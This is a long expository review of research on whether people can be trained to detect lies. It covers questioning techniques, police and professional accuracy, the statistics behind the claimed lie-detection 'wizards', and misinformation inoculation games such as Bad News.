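In all the training described so far, people judge whatever the speaker happens to say or do. Another approach is to train interviewers to ask questions that make liars and honest people answer differently.

*Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* (Masip, Martínez and colleagues, 2018) shows how much the questions can matter. The study used interviews with 24 people who had committed a mock crime and 24 who had done innocent tasks. The guilty could find out about the innocent tasks beforehand and use them as an alibi. Interviewers asked for specific facts, including minor ones such as how many chairs were in an office, and demanded quick answers. A week later, they repeated the interview without warning.

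Liars had prepared for the main questions and knew less about the minor details, so they more often gave evasive answers or changed their answers the second time. The researchers told students and police officers to look for evasiveness, inconsistency or both in the transcripts. These readers' accuracy ranged from 60% to over 90% depending on the instructions, and those who used both cues did best. Readers without instructions were right about 75% of the time.

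The original interviewers were right only 54% of the time, but each conducted just one of a suspect's two interviews and so could not compare the answers. Much of the improvement therefore came from having two sets of answers to the same awkward questions, which helped even readers who had learned nothing about cues. The instructions improved accuracy further for readers who got the best combination. However, all the results come from one mock crime, and a suspect who has had weeks to prepare, or who refuses to answer quickly, may be harder to catch.

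The strongest evidence that security staff can learn to question people well is Ormerod and Dando's airport trial, where agents using active questioning caught about two-thirds of the mock passengers and agents looking for suspicious signs caught 3%. Active questioning tests whether passengers know what they would know if their story were true. For example, an agent might ask someone who claims to work in a city how they usually get to the office. An honest traveller can answer easily, but a liar has to invent an answer that fits everything they have said so far and that the agent may be able to check.

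Extra suspicion is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Agents who could not tell liars from honest passengers would have had to suspect about two-thirds of all travellers to catch two-thirds of the liars, which would hardly be practical at an airport. But even when agents can detect liars this well, most of the people they suspect may be honest. If one traveller in 1,000 were lying, and agents caught two-thirds of the liars but wrongly suspected 5% of the honest travellers, only about 1.3% of the people they suspected would be liars.

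The evidence is mixed on questioning that makes lying more mentally demanding, such as asking for a story in reverse order. Brennen and Magnussen cite a meta-analysis in which trained observers reached 75% accuracy in the best-controlled studies, but it found signs of selective publication and serious design problems. Verschuere and colleagues cite an estimate of 60% for this approach, or 55% after correcting for selective publication. For practical use, Brennen and Magnussen recommend a simpler method, in which interviewers let people give a free account before gradually revealing what they already know, so that liars are more likely to contradict the evidence.

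In *Translating theory into practice*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues found that learning to question people in this way is difficult. They evaluated a one-day workshop that taught 27 British detectives ten techniques, such as asking suspects to draw what they had seen or playing them an example of a very detailed account. Each detective interviewed one mock suspect in the morning, before the training, and another in the afternoon.

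The detectives' accuracy rose from 59% (16 of 27 verdicts) in the morning to 74% (20 of 27) in the afternoon. They judged every honest suspect correctly both times, and the number of liars they caught rose from two of 13 to seven of 14. If they had given their seven afternoon "lie" verdicts at random, all seven would have fallen on liars only about once in 260 times, so by then they could probably tell some liars from honest people.

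It is less clear whether they learned this at the workshop. In the morning the detectives believed 25 of the 27 suspects, which left little chance to show any skill they already had. They may also have been readier to doubt the next suspect after believing one. Their more detailed ratings do suggest some real improvement, because the gap between their truthfulness ratings for honest suspects and for liars grew from about 5 points out of 100 to 22. But the study had no control group of detectives who did two interviews without the training.

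The detectives put little of the workshop into practice. Vrij and colleagues checked the transcripts for four techniques that are easy to recognize. On average, the detectives thought they had used 2.6 of them but had used only about one as taught. Nine of the 27 had used none. Detectives who asked more questions of the kind taught were also more accurate (a correlation of 0.44), but this may be because better interviewers found the techniques easier to apply.

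Many detectives also asked about the wrong things. In one of the mock crimes, honest suspects had stayed in a restaurant for about 15 minutes, while liars had gone in but not stayed. About 54% of the detectives' questions were about what happened before the suspect went in, when liars and honest suspects had done the same things, and only 11% were about what happened inside. Some detectives asked about the restaurant's layout, which liars could describe because they had seen it. Perhaps as a result, liars gave about as much detail as honest suspects, so the amount of detail, which had worked so well as a cue in Verschuere's interviews, was of no use here. Because the detectives did not realize how few of the techniques they were using, a longer course would probably need instructors to go through recordings of practice interviews with them.

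## Are police and other professionals better at it?

On average, police officers and other professionals are no better than students at telling lies from truths. A few professional groups have scored well, and officers usually do better with lies from real criminal cases than with laboratory lies. But lies from real cases may be easier for everyone to detect. When researchers showed the same real-case lies to police officers and students, the police did only 4 points better.

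### Groups that scored well

The best-known evidence that some people are expert at detecting lies is *Who Can Catch a Liar?*, a 1991 study by Paul Ekman and the psychologist Maureen O'Sullivan. According to Science News' *Deception Detection*, about 500 people, including Secret Service agents, federal polygraph examiners and judges, watched ten one-minute videos of nurses who said they were watching pleasant nature films. Half the nurses were really watching gruesome medical films, and the researchers had given them a nursing-related reason to hide their reactions.

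Vrij reports in *Why Professionals Fail to Catch Liars and How They Can Improve* that the Secret Service agents were right 64% of the time. Police officers and polygraph examiners each scored 56%, and university students 53%. The agents' score is unlikely to be luck, because chance would rarely move the average of 34 people by more than about 5 points. But their advantage over the students amounts to about one more correct answer on a ten-video test.

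Ekman, O'Sullivan and the communication researcher Mark Frank found more successful groups in *A Few Can Catch a Liar* (1999), which used videos of people lying or telling the truth about their opinions. Twenty-three federal officers scored 73%, 43 sheriffs 67%, and 107 clinical psychologists 68%. A mixed group of other law-enforcement officers scored only 51%.

All three successful groups had a special interest or skill in deception, so they don't represent their professions. Their scores also can't show that the work made them skilled. People who are already good at spotting lies may be more likely to choose such work, or their superiors may choose them for it.

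### What the averages show

Bond and DePaulo found 19 studies in which experts and non-experts judged the same messages. They counted as experts anyone whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. Across 20 comparisons, the experts did very slightly worse (d = −0.025, confidence interval −0.105 to 0.055). On a test of 16 statements, about the usual length, that interval runs from about 1.3 percentage points worse to 0.7 percentage points better.

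*Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) combined 108 studies with 16,537 participants and found a similar result. Professionals' accuracy averaged 55.5%, compared with 54.2% for other people. Neither experience nor confidence was significantly related to accuracy.

These averages count against the idea that a career spent dealing with liars generally teaches people to recognize them. They don't refute the Secret Service result, since one group could be unusually good while most are ordinary. Bond and DePaulo think chance is the most plausible explanation for occasional scores of about 70%, which come from only some of the people or tests in a study.

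Lies told by children are a small exception. A review summarized in Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* found that professionals such as social workers, police officers and teachers did slightly better than lay people.

### Lies with serious consequences

Defenders of police ability object that most tests use trivial lies told by students, unlike the lies officers hear at work. Vrij notes that the students are also probably more intelligent than the average suspect, which may affect how well they lie.

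O'Sullivan, Frank, Hurley and colleagues (2009), in *Police Lie Detection Accuracy*, tested the objection about trivial lies using 23 studies of 31 police groups in eight countries. They counted a lie as high-stakes if it was personally involving or could bring the liar substantial rewards or punishments. Officers who judged such lies were significantly more accurate than those who judged low-stakes lies.

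This supports the claim that officers do better on serious lies, but it doesn't show that they do better than anyone else. If serious lies are easier to detect, students should do better on them too. The 23 studies also included both of Ekman's papers, so the analysis partly restates the results it was meant to explain.

It left out at least one unfavourable study. In 2001, Vrij and Samantha Mann showed police officers press conferences at which people asked for help finding missing relatives. Some of the speakers had killed the relatives. According to Kassin and colleagues, the officers did no better than chance. There may have been a good reason to exclude this study, but the lies in it were extremely serious.

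The most realistic tests use recordings of real police interviews. In *Detecting true lies*, Mann, Vrij and Bull showed 99 ordinary British officers 54 truths and lies told by suspects. The researchers used other evidence, such as forensic findings or reliable witnesses, to establish which statements were true. The officers correctly judged 66.2% of the lies and 63.6% of the truths. This gives a d′ of about 0.77, around three times the average for untrained people, with almost no bias towards answering "truth" or "lie". Four similar studies found accuracy between 64% and 72%.

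None of the five studies had lay people judge the same recordings, because the researchers were not free to show them to the public. Kassin and colleagues also object that the officers in Mann's study judged single statements and never had to decide whether a suspect was guilty.

The choice of statements could also make such tests easier. In a related study of how suspects behave, the same researchers compared one man's detailed, true account of helping to kill someone with his later false denial of any involvement. Anyone shown that pair could judge both correctly by assuming that people rarely confess falsely to murder, without noticing anything about the man's behaviour.

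### The same real lies, judged by students

Public appeals avoid the problem of confidentiality because anyone may watch them. In *High stakes lies*, Wright Whelan, Wagstaff and Wheatcroft (2015) collected 36 appeals about missing or murdered relatives. In 18, a court later convicted the speaker of involvement in the crime. In the other 18, a court convicted someone else, or the relative turned up and there was no evidence of a crime. The observers were 70 British police officers and 37 students, who skipped any case they recognized.

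The police averaged 72% and the students 68%. The students scored 14 points above the 54% average in ordinary experiments, so most of the officers' success probably came from the material rather than from being police officers.

The remaining 4 points were statistically significant, but experience doesn't seem to explain them. Detectives who routinely interviewed suspects did no better than firearms officers who didn't, and accuracy was unrelated to years of service (a correlation of −0.09). The officers did better only on the deceptive appeals, and the groups didn't differ significantly on the honest ones.

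Part of the advantage may have come from memory. Firearms officers recognized an average of 2.4 appeals and detectives recognized 3.5, compared with 1.1 for students. If the officers also partly remembered two other cases, well enough to get them right, that alone would have raised their scores by nearly 2 points.

It's also unclear why these observers did so much better than the officers in Vrij and Mann's 2001 study, who judged the same kind of appeal. Wright Whelan and colleagues gave their observers a short summary of each case, including how the speaker was related to the victim and whether anyone had found a body. This could have helped both groups, because some relatives are more likely suspects than others. Or the liars in this collection may have been less convincing than those in the 2001 study.

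The majority verdict was right in 92% of cases, while the average person was right in 71%. When people judge separately, many of their errors cancel out.

### Officers who ask the questions

The highest police score comes from an experiment in which officers questioned people themselves, as real detectives do, rather than only watching recordings. Wachi, Kuraishi and colleagues (2017), in *Police officers' ability to detect lies within a deception paradigm*, had 11 Japanese officers interview 234 men who had done a problem-solving task. During the task, an actor posing as another participant had asked each man for an answer, and some had broken the rules by giving him one. The officers correctly classified more than 90% of the men as guilty or innocent.

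Some of these judgments were easy because 74 of the men admitted to cheating. The officers were right about 140 of the 160 who made no admission (87.5%), so the admissions raised overall accuracy by only about 4 points.

Even 87.5% is hard to compare with other results without knowing how many of these 160 men were guilty. Suppose half of the 234 had cheated and nobody confessed falsely. The 74 admissions would leave 43 guilty men and 117 innocent ones, and an officer who believed every denial would be right 73% of the time. The officers probably had real success beyond that, but 87.5% should not be compared directly with a 50% guessing rate.

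They also had help that observers in most experiments lack. Palo Alto University's *Interview Style and Deception Detection* reports that the officers knew the facts of the case and began by letting each man give his own account. When they judged correctly, they relied on what the men said. The officers averaged 20 years of service, including 10 as detectives. We don't know how much that experience contributed, because no untrained interviewers did the same task.

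Knowing the facts can make even a fluent liar easy to catch. Vrij describes a murder suspect who told detectives in detail about his visit to a village market on the afternoon in question. The detectives knew he was lying because the market had been cancelled that day. Access to such facts is a real professional advantage, but a student who knew about the cancellation would have caught him just as easily.

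Confronting suspects with evidence did not always help either. The officers in Wachi's study used three styles of interview, and when they presented evidence, they were more likely to believe guilty men who denied cheating. Some of these men presumably explained the evidence away.

### Judging confessions

Detectives also have to decide whether a confession is true. To test this ability, Kassin and colleagues filmed inmates of a Massachusetts prison. Each man confessed to the crime he was in prison for, then made up a confession to another inmate's crime based on a one- or two-sentence description. The researchers played ten of these confessions, five true and five false, each by a different man, to 61 students and the 57 investigators.

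The students were right 58.8% of the time and the investigators 48.3%, but the investigators were more confident, with an average rating of 7.35 out of 10 compared with 6.21 for the students. Both groups did better when they heard the confessions without seeing them.

| Result | Students | Investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, audio only | 64.1% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, video | 53.4% | 42.1% |
| True confessions believed | 62.9% | 63.8% |
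| False confessions believed | 46.1% | 67.1% |

The investigators and students believed true confessions about equally often, but the investigators also believed two-thirds of the false ones. The investigators' d′ was about −0.09, compared with 0.43 for the students.

The investigators may have had a good reason to believe most confessions, since most real ones are presumably true, but that assumption would mislead them in an experiment where half the confessions were false. Kassin and colleagues tested this explanation in a second experiment with 20 other investigators and 21 other students, all of whom knew that exactly half the confessions were true.

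These investigators believed 51.5% of the confessions, compared with 65.4% in the first experiment, but they were right only 48.5% of the time. Their accuracy was about 6 points higher than the first group's on the same videos, but that difference is too small to be reliable with so few people. Their confidence remained high, at 7.03, compared with 5.74 for the students.

The assumption about base rates can therefore explain why police believed so many false confessions, but not why they failed to tell them from true ones. The experiment is weaker evidence that students are better judges than police, because everyone judged the same ten men, and two or three convincing liars could have misled the investigators more than the students. On average, other comparisons show no difference between professionals and lay people.

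### Confidence and beliefs about lying

Professionals are often more confident than lay people without being more accurate. In Vrij's summary of ten earlier studies, professionals averaged 55% accuracy, and he puts the usual figure for lay people at 57%. Kassin and colleagues found that the more confident participants in their first experiment were, if anything, less accurate (a correlation of −0.23). With the public appeals, however, people were more confident when they were right.

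Part of the problem may be that police believe the same myths about lying as everyone else. Vrij reports that 75% of police officers think liars look away, and that police manuals encourage this belief. *Beliefs, confidence, and attribution bias regarding deception cues* (2025) compared 124 officers with 182 lay people and found that their beliefs about cues were similarly inaccurate. Participants who were more confident about the cues expected liars to show them more often. Participants also expected strangers to look away and change posture more when lying than they themselves or people close to them would.

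This matters for police work because suspects are nearly always strangers. An officer who is sure that liars constantly give themselves away will find something suspicious in most interviews, since honest people fidget too. But the study measured people's beliefs, not how well they detect lies, and Hartwig and Bond's analysis suggests that people's stated beliefs have little influence on their verdicts.

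Mann and colleagues found some evidence that police officers' beliefs about cues to deception matter. Officers who mentioned popular cues such as gaze were less accurate, while those who mentioned the suspect's story were more accurate. Both results are correlations, and the officers who mentioned the story may have been paying closer attention to the recordings.

### Why experience teaches so little

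Most evidence does not show that police get better at detecting lies with experience. In the confession study, investigators with more years of service were less accurate (a correlation of −0.26). However, Mann and colleagues found that officers who considered themselves more experienced at interviewing suspects were more accurate.

One likely reason is that officers seldom find out whether they were right. The truth may emerge months later or never, and by then the officer may not remember what made the suspect seem honest or dishonest. Bond and DePaulo note that Ekman lists inadequate feedback from errors among his explanations for poor lie detection.

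The feedback that officers do receive is also biased towards confirming their suspicions. If an officer believes a liar and lets him go, the case may stay unsolved and nobody may ever link the liar to it. If the officer disbelieves a guilty suspect, further investigation or an interrogation may produce proof.

Suppose an officer with no ability to detect lies assesses 100 suspects, half of them guilty, and accuses 50 at random. About 25 of the accused will be guilty. Suppose 15 of these later confess or leave evidence that proves their guilt, evidence clears only five of the 25 innocent people accused, and nobody checks the 50 suspects the officer believed. The officer will learn the truth in 20 cases and find that he or she was right in 15 of them, so will appear to be 75% accurate despite guessing.

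Some of this apparent success can also be false. In 1989, five boys aged 14 to 16 confessed to attacking a jogger in New York's Central Park. They soon withdrew their confessions, but juries convicted them. In 2002, a man already in prison for rape and murder confessed to attacking her alone, and DNA tests supported his account. Until then, the boys' confessions and convictions would have seemed to confirm the judgment of anyone who had thought them guilty.

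Better feedback might not be enough to solve the problem, since even immediate and reliable feedback helped people only slightly in the training experiments.

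## Do lie-detection "wizards" exist?

Professionals do no better than students on average, but the average could hide a few people who are far better than everyone else. In 2004, O'Sullivan and Ekman reported finding 29 such people, whom they called wizards. They tested thousands of people so briefly that luck alone could have produced 29 high scorers. It is therefore still unproven that these people have a rare skill, though exceptional judges haven't been ruled out.

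### How the search worked

O'Sullivan and Ekman described the search in a book chapter, *The Wizards of Deception Detection*, after testing more than 12,000 professionals. The journalist January Payne reported in *TEST OF TRUTH If sleeping dogs lie, wizards will spot it* that the count had reached 31 wizards among more than 13,000 volunteers, who included lawyers, police officers and therapists.

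Volunteers first watched ten short videos of people lying or telling the truth about a strongly held opinion, such as whether they supported the death penalty. They reported their scores by a show of hands. O'Sullivan and Ekman invited those who said they had at least nine right to take two more tests of ten videos each. In one, an interviewer questioned people about stealing $50. The other was Ekman and O'Sullivan's earlier test, in which nurses lied or told the truth about the films they were watching. Anyone who got at least eight right on either of these two tests counted as a wizard.

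If enough people are tested, some can meet even a seemingly demanding standard, such as nine out of ten followed by eight out of ten, by luck. If 12,000 people each tossed a coin ten times, about 12 of them would get ten heads by chance alone.

### How many people would pass by luck

Bond and Uysal (2007), in *On Lie Detection "Wizards"*, calculated how many ordinary people would meet the standard. (This is Charles Bond, who also co-wrote the reviews with DePaulo and Hartwig.) They assumed that everyone had the same accuracy as college students on these tests, which was 56% for opinions, 60% for the theft and 50% for emotions. The chance that one such person would pass is:

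0.0270 × (0.1701 + 0.0553 − 0.0094) = 0.00583

The first number is the chance of getting at least nine right on the opinion test. The numbers in brackets are the chance of getting at least eight right on the theft test, the chance of getting at least eight right on the emotion test, and the chance of doing both. Bond and Uysal subtract the last number because adding the other two double-counts people who pass both tests.

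Multiplying the result by 12,000 gives 70 people. The component probabilities are slightly too high, and exact binomial formulas give 69. If everyone had guessed, Bond and Uysal's method would predict 14.7 people qualifying, and the exact formulas 13.7. Guessing could therefore account for nearly half of the 29 wizards O'Sullivan and Ekman found. The ordinary ability of students, with some luck, could account for more than twice as many wizards as they found.

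The calculation assumes that all 12,000 people took all three tests, so it doesn't show that 29 is suspiciously few. Payne's report that volunteers saw "up to three" sets of videos suggests that many did not take all three. Most people never got an invitation, and nobody knows how many of those invited accepted. If all 12,000 were as accurate as students, about 322 would get at least nine right on the opinion test. The next table shows how many of them would qualify as wizards by luck, depending on how many went on to take the other two tests.

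| People who took the other two tests | Expected to pass, at students' accuracy | Expected to pass by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | 5 |
| 100 | 21 | 11 |
| 136 | 29 | 14 |
| 200 | 43 | 21 |
| 322 | 69 | 34 |

If about 136 people took the other tests, luck and ordinary ability could explain every wizard. If only 50 did, 29 passes would be far more than expected from luck, and many of the wizards would probably have had real skill. The show of hands adds to the uncertainty because someone who miscounted or exaggerated could still get an invitation, so more than 322 people might have had a chance of passing the later tests.

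### O'Sullivan's defence

O'Sullivan replied to Bond and Uysal in the same journal with *Unicorns or Tiger Woods*. The title refers to the question of whether expert lie detectors are mythical or, like the golfer, rare but real. She was still defending the project in *Is Le Mot Juste?* (2013), and reported that there were 50 wizards by then.

One of her points there is that none of the thousands of college students examined had qualified, which suggests that wizards come from people with relevant experience. But if the students took all three tests, some should have qualified by guessing alone. The chapter defines a wizard as someone who scores at least 80% on two of the three. A person who guesses has about a 0.9% chance of doing that, so about 17 of 2,000 guessing students should have qualified, and the chance that none would is less than one in a million. Most of the students must have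 taken fewer tests, or else nobody followed up their scores. Their absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that experience matters.

Her evidence about professions is better. She gives average scores for 28 of the wizards, 18 from police work and 10 therapists or psychologists. The last column of the table below gives the calculated average that ordinary people with students' accuracy would have if they had qualified by luck.

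| Test | Police wizards | Therapist wizards | Lucky ordinary judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion (used for screening) | 88% | 89% | – |
| Theft | 88% | 61% | 77% |
| Emotion | 69% | 82% | 57% |

The therapists did much better on the emotion test. If people had qualified by luck, therapists and police officers alike would mostly have done so through the theft test, because it is easier. O'Sullivan argues that this pattern makes sense if people become expert in the kinds of lies they meet at work, and luck alone is very unlikely to sort people by profession in this way.

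The pattern could still arise without any wizards. Suppose ordinary therapists, as a group, were right 65% of the time about emotions and 55% about the theft. Those who qualified by luck would average about 78% on emotions and 61% on the theft, close to what the therapist wizards scored. The police scores are harder to explain this way because they were well above those averages on both tests. They are probably the project's best evidence that some of its wizards had real ability, although they might have been able to get only 70% right, not 90%.

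### What the wizards say they do

O'Sullivan thinks wizards matter even if they are rare, because trainers could learn more from people who can detect lies than from the many who cannot. She says most research is on "the pack, rather than the leader". She therefore interviewed wizards for two to four hours each, replaying all 30 videos and asking them to say whatever came into their minds. She did the same with a matched group who had not scored well.

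Many of the wizards' comments were about single words. Abigail, a 26-year-old law student, noticed that one man said "money" more softly than his other words. She decided that money was special to him, so she didn't believe him when he said he didn't need it. Daniel, an arbitrator, noticed that a man who was lying about his opinion said "they" should not be executed, instead of "people" or "criminals". Daniel thought this sounded detached, though he called it "not conclusive".

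According to O'Sullivan, both groups began with an overall impression of the speaker. The wizards then considered other interpretations, while the comparison group tended to keep their first impression and ignore inconsistencies even when they noticed them. This is a plausible account of good judgment, and a course could teach it.

But the interviews can't show that these habits caused the high scores. The wizards were explaining verdicts they had already given, and those who had counted their own scores on the opinion test had presumably heard the right answers. People are also often wrong about which cues they use, as Hartwig and Bond found when they compared stated cues with actual ones. O'Sullivan chose the quotations as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often honest speakers also said "money" softly or called murderers "they". To find out whether the wizards' methods work,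 a researcher would have to teach them to other people and test those people on new speakers.

### Two correctional officers

The most direct support for the existence of wizards comes from two experiments reported in 2008 by the psychologist Gary Bond (not the Bond of Bond and Uysal). He designed them to find experts and then test them again. He showed students and law-enforcement staff videos of paroled felons who were lying or telling the truth. The two people who stood out were Native American women who worked as correctional officers for the Bureau of Indian Affairs. They scored over 80% in the first assessment and 90% in the second.

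The first result means little by itself, because anyone who tests enough people will find a few high scores. The second is much better evidence, because luck on one test does not carry over to the next. A judge with the usual 54% accuracy would get at least nine out of ten right about 2% of the time, and at least 18 out of 20 less than 0.1% of the time. Two such scores from people picked out in advance would be very unlikely by chance, unless many other high scorers also took the second test and did badly.

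The officers were good at telling lies from truths and had no clear bias towards "lie" or "truth", so they were not just suspicious of felons. Gary Bond also tracked their eye movements and concluded that they used nonverbal cues to reach fast, accurate decisions. This is surprising, because those cues are weak in most studies. Perhaps people who work in corrections learn how offenders behave. If so, the two officers might be expert judges only of offenders, which would fit O'Sullivan's idea that expertise depends on the kind of lie.

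### How much judges differ

Another way to look for exceptional judges is to test whether people's scores vary more than they would by chance. *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (Bond and DePaulo, 2008) did this for 247 samples.

On a test of 16 statements, chance alone gives the scores of equally able judges a standard deviation of about 12.5 points. Real differences in ability would widen that spread, to about 13.4 points if ability had a standard deviation of 5 points. An analyst can therefore estimate how much people really differ in ability by subtracting the variance that chance predicts from the variance in the actual scores.

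Bond and DePaulo estimated that people's true ability to detect lies varies very little, with a standard deviation of less than 1 percentage point. They found that the best judges' scores were no higher than the top scores chance would produce. Judges differed more in how readily they believed people. The largest differences were between the people being judged, some of whom seemed much more honest than others whether or not they were lying.

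Suppose someone gets 13 out of 16 right, or 81%. If people's true accuracy averages 54%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best estimate of that person's true accuracy is only about 58%. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the best estimate is barely above 54%, and nearly all of the gap between the score and the average was luck.

These estimates assume that ability follows a bell curve, and wizards would be exceptions to it. If one person in 1,000 were right 85% of the time and everyone else 54%, the standard deviation of ability would still be only about 1 point. A small spread therefore rules out large differences among ordinary people, but not a very rare talent.

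O'Sullivan similarly objected that most of the judges in this research were college students with little experience, feedback or motivation, and that most of the lies had low stakes. Her point about the judges is reasonable, because a review dominated by students provides little evidence about a few unusual professionals. Her point about stakes supports her case less, because students did nearly as well as police on the high-stakes public appeals that Wright Whelan and colleagues studied.

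She also thought Bond and DePaulo were inconsistent in calling people's average ability nontrivial in 2006 and then finding no evidence of ability in 2008. But the two findings are compatible, because people could all be slightly better than chance and hardly differ in ability.

Pigott and Wu raised statistical concerns in *Methodological Issues in Meta-Analyzing Standard Deviations*, a 2008 comment on the analysis. Averaging standard deviations is less familiar than averaging means and harder to do well. With 41 judges, a typical number, chance alone shifts the observed standard deviation by about 1.4 points either way. That is more than the 0.9-point difference in observed standard deviation between a group with equal abilities and one whose abilities have a standard deviation of 5. A single study therefore provides almost no evidence about how much its judges differ in ability, and the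 conclusion depends on combining many studies correctly. Bond and DePaulo replied with several alternative analyses, which gave similar results.

Newer data support the view that people differ little in their ability to detect lies. In the second study of *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, published in 2018, some people judged 54 videos and others judged 18, all showing the same ten speakers. Their average accuracy was 55.7%. The reliability of judges' scores was very low, so people who did well on some of the videos were not much more likely than others to do well on the rest. Speakers' scores were highly reliable, both for how easy their lies were to detect and for how believable they seemed.

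It is less clear whether that difference belongs to the speakers. Many studies use a single statement from each speaker, so they can't distinguish someone who is always easy to read from someone who was unconvincing once. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* used several statements per speaker and more than 45,000 judgments to separate the two. It did not support the claim that accuracy depends on the speaker, so a person whose lie is obvious in one video may be convincing in the next.

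All the wizards saw the same 30 videos, so a habit of judgment that happened to suit those videos would look like a general talent. The same problem applies to anyone who scores highly on a short test. Other researchers could not easily check for this in most studies because, as *Deceptively simple* points out, articles usually say little about how researchers chose their recordings and rarely publish examples.

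Some people may be consistently better than others at detecting particular kinds of lies. In *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009), university students judged videos in two sessions a week apart. Students who did well in one session tended to do well in the other when the videos showed children answering yes-or-no questions about something they might have done wrong, but scores in the two sessions were not significantly related when the videos showed adults giving true or invented accounts. The students found every kind of lie hard to detect, so even the consistent differences were among mostly poor judges.

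### A test that could find one

Finding a wizard requires a test long enough that ordinary people almost never pass by luck. The next table is based on a hypothetical 12,000 people who are right 54% of the time and need 80% to pass. The last column shows how often a real expert, someone who is right 85% of the time, would pass the same test.

| Statements in the test | Ordinary people who pass by luck | Chance that a real expert passes |
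|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,067 | 82% |
| 20 | 182 | 83% |
| 50 | 1.4 | 88% |
| 100 | Fewer than 0.001 | 93% |

If 29 more people in the room were experts, about 24 of them would pass the ten-statement test, along with more than 1,000 people who were just lucky. An organization that used one such test to choose staff, such as detectives or raters of AI outputs, would mostly choose people who had guessed well by luck. On the 100-statement test, practically everyone who passed would be an expert. The statements would need to come from many different speakers, and the researchers would need to mark the answers themselves.

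They would also have to fix the pass mark in advance. The wizard project seems to have relaxed its standard at some point. Scores on a ten-video test go up in steps of 10 points, so the police wizards' average of 88% on the opinion test means that some of them got only eight right, while Bond and Uysal examined a standard of nine. Among 12,000 ordinary people with students' accuracy, lowering the opinion test's pass mark from nine to eight would raise the number who qualify from 69 to about 284.

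Everyone who passes should then take a second test with new speakers, and researchers should report all the results, including failures. Real experts would score about 85% again, while lucky people would fall back to about 54%. Using a different kind of lie in part of the second test would show whether the skill is general or, as the results from O'Sullivan's police officers and therapists suggest, limited to familiar lies.

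Nobody appears to have run such a search on a large scale, but it would be feasible. With one-minute videos, giving 12,000 people a ten-statement test would take 2,000 hours of viewing, and giving a new 100-statement test to the 1,100 or so who passed would take about 1,800 more. The short first test would miss nearly a fifth of the real experts, but if they were as common as O'Sullivan and Ekman thought, more than 20 should pass both tests.

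## Does training work better against online and machine-made deception?

People have no speaker to watch when they judge a headline, an email or a face on a screen, so trainers have to teach them to examine the message or image itself. Such training has worked very well for one kind of computer-generated face and hardly at all for phishing emails. Researchers still disagree about whether popular training games about false news help players tell true from false or just make them distrust everything.

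### Games against misinformation

In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire suggested that people who see a weak form of an argument, along with a rebuttal, will resist stronger forms later. He called this inoculation, because a vaccine prepares the body for a virus in a similar way. The psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden turned the idea into a free browser game, Bad News. Players run a fake-news business and try to gain followers without losing their credibility. The game takes about 15 minutes, and players use six techniques: impersonation, emotional language, polarization, conspiracy theories, attacks on opponents, and trolling. It has been played more than a million times. A shorter game, Go Viral!, covers three techniques found in false stories about COVID-19.

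In early studies, players rated the reliability of headlines from 1 to 7 before and after the game. In the first and largest, with about 14,000 players, ratings of false headlines fell while ratings of true ones hardly changed. Roozenbeek and van der Linden concluded that the game made people better at spotting misinformation.

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyzed data from that paper and four others to test whether players had become better at telling true headlines from false ones or just more distrustful. Some of the earlier papers had left ratings of true headlines out of the main analysis or had not reported them, so their results could not show which had happened.

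The reanalysis treats each point on the rating scale as a possible cutoff between "true" and "false". For each cutoff, it plots the share of true headlines that players rated at or above it against the share of false ones. The area under the curve is the chance that a player rates a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a player who guesses and 1 for a player who rates every true headline above every false one. Unlike d′, it does not depend on bell curves of equal width.

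This measure of discrimination rose by an effect size of 0.17 in the eight groups that played one of the games. It also rose by 0.09 in the five control groups, which played Tetris or did nothing, and the difference between players and controls was not significant. Response bias moved towards distrust by 0.57 among players and 0.16 among controls, a significant difference. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games mainly make people more suspicious.

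The result does not rule out a useful gain in discrimination, because the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.22 to 0.38 for the games' advantage. But even an effect of 0.17 is small. In the largest study, it raised the area from 0.88 to 0.91, or about three more correct orderings in every 100 pairs of headlines. That study had no control group, and its two true headlines were about such well-known events that players already rated them near the top of the scale.

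*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence because it reports new experiments with more true items. Four teams at the University of Victoria in Canada randomly assigned 353 students to play either Bad News or Tetris. The students rated 24 false tweets and eight true ones before and after playing. Among those who played Bad News, belief in the false tweets fell by 0.58 and belief in the true ones by 0.51. These students did not get better at telling true tweets from false ones, and the results were about eight times as likely if the game has no effect on this ability as if it has one. After playing, someone who sees mostly true posts would doubt more true posts than false ones.

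The most favourable result for the original game came from India, where another team found that discrimination improved by 0.45 among 1,002 adults. Everyone judged one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and reversed the order of the sets for about half. They found no significant change in discrimination or bias. Discrimination did not improve significantly even among those who saw the headlines in the original order, so easier headlines may not fully explain the earlier result.

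### Adding feedback to the games

Roozenbeek and van der Linden changed the games in response to the criticism. They worked with Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) on *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, which added an exercise where players judge headlines or posts and learn whether they were right.

Two of their six experiments randomly assigned about 500 people in all to play Bad News with or without feedback. A week later, they rated posts they had seen before the game but had received no feedback on. In the first of the two, players who had received feedback trusted false posts less and true posts more than those who had only played. The second compared three kinds of feedback. All three raised trust in true posts, and two significantly lowered trust in false ones. Telling players only whether they were right worked at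 least as well as also asking them to name the technique.

General suspicion cannot explain these results, because trust in true and false posts moved in opposite directions. But the test had only three true posts, and some of the feedback taught players to give extreme ratings. Higham and his colleagues warn that comparing average ratings can make people seem to have become better at telling true from false when they haven't. For example, someone who rated every false post 3 and every true post 5 might switch to 1 and 7 after such feedback. The gap between the averages would triple, even though this person could already tell the posts apart perfectly.

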